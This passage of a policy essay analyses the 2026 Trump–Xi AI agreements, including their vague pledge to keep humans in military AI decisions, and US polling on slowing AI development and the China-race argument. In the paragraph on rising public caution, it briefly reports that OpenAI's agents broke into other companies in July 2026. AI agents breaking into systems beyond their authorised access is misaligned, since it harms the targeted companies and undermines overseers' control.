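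Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for their third summit of the year. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed that AI should have minimum guardrails. Trump did not explain what he meant by "at least minimum guardrails," and he again rejected strong regulation. He said both men were very interested in superintelligence but had not gone into what it meant.

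AI was a small part of the talks between the presidents, who also discussed about $60 billion in tariff cuts, Chinese purchases of American farm products, oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and a trade truce that was due to expire in January. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and warm words on both sides, but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips and export controls. The new rule on overseas data centers, which Washington had announced three days earlier, took effect the day the two men met.

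Bessent gave the fullest account on November 20. He said the presidents wanted humans to take part in any military decision that used AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions." *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He also insisted it had nothing to do with competition.

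That claim is easier to accept if the promise is weak. A rule requiring a person to approve each shot would directly affect military competition, because in drone combat or missile defense a force that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. A rule that lets machines choose targets after a general approves the operation would affect it much less. Bessent did not say which rule he meant. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

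The promise goes beyond the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It is therefore the part of either summit most likely to be a concession.

### Was anything conceded?

| Announcement | What it asked of the United States | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel, September | To talk to Beijing about AI incidents | How notification would work |
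| The term "super intelligence," September | To use a new name | What the name covers |
| Minimum guardrails, November | Nothing specific | What the guardrails are |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Not to let AI act alone in major military actions | What counts as major, and how anyone would check |

None of these announcements required an American company to delay a model or the Pentagon to cancel a program. The incident channel could become a real commitment if it required each side to report accidents that revealed what its systems could do, and the military promise could become one if the governments defined it strictly. As of early December, the two governments had taken neither step.

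The clearest case of a government restraining AI companies in 2026 came before either summit. According to Parekh's September account, in June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Trump's government could evidently hold AI companies back when it wanted to, but it did not offer to do so in exchange for anything from Xi.

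Domestic reaction to the summits was mild, at least on AI. Coverage focused on the agreements' vagueness and the unresolved dispute over chips, and prominent hawks do not appear to have accused Trump of giving AI away. Sacks, who attacked Amodei's plan, worked for the president who had made the agreements. Republican loyalty and Trump's reputation for toughness on trade could explain some of this silence, but critics would also have had trouble identifying what the country had lost.

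The agreements therefore fit best with the cases in which a leader conceded nothing. They resemble Eisenhower's uranium pool more than Kennedy's test ban, but Eisenhower opened with a long account of American power to make his offer sound safe. Trump hardly needed to, because he kept saying that he would not slow down. In May, Bessent had cited America's lead in AI to justify talking to China, but in November he defended the military promise as entirely separate from the AI race.

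Compensation is a less convincing explanation. The chip rule probably pleased hawks, and its timing would have made it harder to accuse Trump of being soft in Shenzhen. But there is no sign that anyone demanded it in exchange for accepting the guardrails, and the government had security reasons to close the gap whether or not Trump met Xi. The rule also took something from China just as Trump was asking it to cooperate.

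Concealment is harder to rule out only weeks after a summit. Trump and Xi may have exchanged private assurances, and vague public language would help hide them. But the concession Beijing is best known to want, access to advanced chips, would be difficult to hide for long because large legal sales would show up in Nvidia's accounts.

Amodei's plan does not yet belong in any of the four groups because no government has adopted it. It is still the better guide to the domestic opposition a real concession on AI would face. His essay did not force anyone to give up chips or cancel a model, but critics were calling it self-sabotage within four days.

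## Polls and message tests on AI restraint

Most Americans seem to want AI to slow down, although critics called Amodei's slowdown a gift to China. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, the week of Xi's visit to Washington. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too quickly.

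A president who slowed AI would therefore start with the support of most Democrats and about half of Republicans. It is less clear how many would keep supporting the slowdown once opponents pointed out its drawbacks, or whether describing restraint as strength would win over anyone else.

### Support for slowing down

The size of the majority depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," while 9 percent were opposed. Asked about the pace of development, 30 percent wanted American companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted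 to slow AI but not stop it. About three weeks before the AP-NORC results came out, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) described a poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

This caution predates the campaign for a slowdown. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. The rise came before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July and before Amodei's essay, and the figure hardly moved afterwards, standing at 53 percent in September. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University (2026) also found that attitudes to AI had cooled in 2026 after improving for two years.

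An October 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three quarters of adults favored slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but Quinnipiac University, which has no comparable stake, got similar results a year later. Amodei and the other executives were mostly expressing views the public already held.

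### Questions that mention China

Most of these questions leave out the argument that opponents of restraint use most, that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears this. A few pollsters have put the argument to voters. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, describes a survey that asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach and a fast one. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) comes from Change Research, which works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarizes a Politico poll published four days after Amodei's essay.

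| Poll | Date | What respondents had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if AI development slows | 86% for, 9% against |
| Fox News, reported by Balara | December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research | April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
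| Politico, reported by Goddard | September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the danger, and perhaps falling behind | Respondents split |

Mentioning China as a reason to hurry did little to reduce support for caution in the Fox News poll. The cautious option stated no drawback, so respondents could choose it while assuming that the United States would keep its lead. Under Politico's question, choosing caution meant accepting that the United States might fall behind, and support dropped to about half, even though 63 percent of the same respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the US lead.

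Change Research's question also included a downside of restraint, and a majority still favored restraint. But it asked about stricter rules, which may sound less drastic than slowing down, and the survey took place in April, before executives and the president were arguing in public about a slowdown. Republicans in the survey were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. Mentioning China can't account for the whole difference between 86 percent and an even split, because the four polls also asked about different policies. A pollster could isolate its effect by asking everyone about the same policy and adding the clause about China for a random half.

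People may care less about outpacing China when the restraint applies to China too. In June 2024, according to TIME, the AI Policy Institute found that 50 percent of voters preferred safety restrictions on every country, while 23 percent wanted to outpace China. The institute favors government oversight of AI, and the question assumed that such restrictions were achievable, which critics of Amodei's plan doubted.

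### Who Americans think is ahead

Most Americans don't believe that the United States is ahead in AI, though Bessent and Amodei both argued that its lead allowed it to be cautious. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from June 22 to 28.

| Which country is more advanced in AI? | All adults | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
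|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12% | 17% | 9% |
| About equal | 18% | 20% | 16% |
| China | 36% | 30% | 43% |
| Not sure | 33% | 33% | 32% |

This finding makes it harder to persuade the public that a country can safely show restraint because it leads. If that argument works mainly on people who already believe the United States is ahead, its initial audience is about one adult in eight. The third who were unsure might accept a president's word that the country leads, but opponents have an easier task, since three times as many people already think China is ahead as think the United States is.

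Believing that the United States leads in AI also doesn't seem to make people cautious. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to think the United States was ahead, yet in the AP-NORC poll they were much more likely to say AI was moving too fast. They may care less about the race. Pew found that 34 percent of Democrats considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

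The same share of Republicans, 54 percent, told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. If both polls are accurate, at least 8 percent of Republicans must hold both views, and the overlap is probably much larger. A confident argument for restraint would have to reach these voters, who want AI to slow down and also want their country to win. A president who could show that the two goals are compatible would be telling them something useful.

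### Tests of different wording

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment on this subject in 2018 and published it in January 2019. They told Americans about an AI arms race with China and randomly varied the argument that followed. Some people read a nationalist case for staying ahead, some a warning that a race could end in catastrophe, and others an appeal to common humanity. Those who read the warning agreed more that the US should cooperate with China than that it should spend more on military AI. No version presented cooperation as a sign of American strength, and the experiment predates ChatGPT by four years.

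No published experiment appears to have tested the newer claim that safety helps the country win. The closest substitute is a survey reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways on June 10 and 11, 2026, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71 percent support overall and 72 percent among both Democrats and Republicans. National-security testing by the government had only 59 percent support overall, with 65 percent among Republicans and 56 percent among Democrats.

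Support for the second proposal, which used security wording, was 7 points lower than for the first among Republicans and 16 points lower among Democrats. The security wording does not seem to have made oversight more attractive to hawks. Support seems to have shifted towards Republicans only because it fell further among Democrats. But the two questions described different policies, and the institute did not assign them at random to comparable groups. Some respondents may have disliked the idea of security agencies running the tests, whatever the purpose.

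In the same survey, support for a local ban on data centers depended on the alternative. When the alternative was allowing them with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When it was allowing them with safety and security requirements, 38 percent chose the ban, which was worded identically. In a real campaign, opponents of a slowdown would try to define the alternative, and they would probably present it as a Chinese victory.

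The boldest wording that presents restraint as strength comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants AI safeguards. For ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters from May 8 to 10 about a possible deal with Beijing, in which Trump could meet China's leaders and "force them to agree to American rules." As the question described them, those rules would keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and let America set the global standard. Seventy-seven percent of respondents supported the deal and 9 percent opposed it.

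For comparison, 49 percent of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported coordinating with allies on standards. The 28-point difference could reflect a preference for forceful wording, but it could also reflect support for Trump, whom only ARI's question named, or greater concern about terrorists than about standards. Under ARI's deal, China would also give way while the United States did almost nothing in return, so we can infer little from Republicans' support about how they would react to a US concession.

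A more useful question in ARI's poll asked about a new AI system that national security experts had found to pose a serious cyber or biological threat. Of these Republicans, 81 percent would let the government delay its release, and 8 percent would not. Such a delay is real restraint, and it would be based on new information and expert judgment, the combination that helped presidents who backed down in the experiment by Levy and colleagues. There was no version without the experts, so their contribution is unknown.

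Few polls present the opposing arguments properly to respondents. A University of Maryland survey did so for a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents considered arguments for and against, including the warning that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway. The arguments in favor did better, at 74 to 81 percent. Afterward, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty and an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 percent in 2024. This included 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats.

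This is the best evidence that majority support for AI arms control can survive the standard objection. It is weaker evidence that support for slowing frontier AI would survive it, because autonomous weapons have an obvious victim and no use in curing diseases or raising incomes. A treaty with an enforcement agency also sounds safer than a promise one country makes alone.

### Why a majority may not protect a leader

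Few Americans choose candidates by their position on AI. In June 2026, the Republican polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) found that 1 percent of voters called AI the country's biggest issue and 4 percent ranked it first or second, compared with 46 percent for the cost of living. The *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), from the progressive group Navigator Research, covered 1,500 likely voters in contested districts in May and found that 1 percent thought AI should be Congress's top priority. In the November elections, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the top issue and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

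Suppose the 40 in every 1,000 voters who rank AI first or second base their vote on it, and 30 of them want restraint. A president who slowed AI would gain at most a net 20 votes, or 2 percentage points. That could decide a close race but wouldn't make up for a bad economy.

Voters do care about data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters in November, though not the most important one. This doesn't contradict the other polls, because a voter can name many major factors but only one top issue. Large majorities also opposed having a data center built nearby, but that is different from wanting OpenAI to train its next model more slowly. Most Republican voters opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

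The people around a leader may weigh AI differently from the public. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April, and only 6 percent expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues. Staff who believe that have little reason to tell a senator that voters will reward a vote for restraint. Donors and companies with billions of dollars invested in AI have strong reason to follow the subject closely, as the campaign against California's safety bill showed in 2024. A president who backs restraint could mildly please 64 percent of the public and still lose money and allies that matter more before the next election.

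Trump's behavior fits this account. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, yet he still rejected strong regulation in November. He evidently did not expect to lose much politically by ignoring the majority. Voters who want restraint also have no obvious champion. Labow reports that 39 percent trusted neither party on AI, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which limits how much an endorsement from Amodei or Altman could help a president.

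The majority has also never faced a determined opposition campaign. One sentence about China in a survey tests support far less than months of advertising against a specific agreement and its drawbacks would. Matt Levendusky, who with Horowitz ran the first experiment on presidents' explanations, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the lack of a partisan divide over AI was striking, and that either party could benefit by convincing the public it had the right approach. The lack of a divide also makes support easier to lose. If a Democratic president slowed AI and Republican leaders spent a year calling it surrender, the 54 percent of Republicans who now think AI is moving too fast might well change their minds.

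### An experiment that would fill the gap

A better test would hold one concession fixed and vary the argument for it. The concession could be a 90-day wait before American companies use a new model to build the next one, with China promising nothing in return. Researchers would first ask people which country they think is ahead in AI. Each person would then be randomly assigned to read a statement from a president who gives no reason for the wait, cites danger, says the country is strong enough to wait, or says that safer AI will help the country win. Half of each group would then read an attack calling the wait a gift to China. Researchers would also vary the president's party and reputation as a hawk or dove.

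To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two arguments when opinion is about evenly divided, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per argument, or 6,400 for all four. That is three times the AP-NORC sample. Testing whether an argument's advantage remains after the attack would take even more people.

Researchers should ask respondents how they would vote as well as whether they approve, then survey them again a few weeks later, after they have had time to forget the president's words or hear someone else's. They should also test the same stories on congressional staff and political donors. If talk of strength persuaded ordinary voters but not those two groups, a president could have public support in the polls and still find the concession too politically damaging to make.
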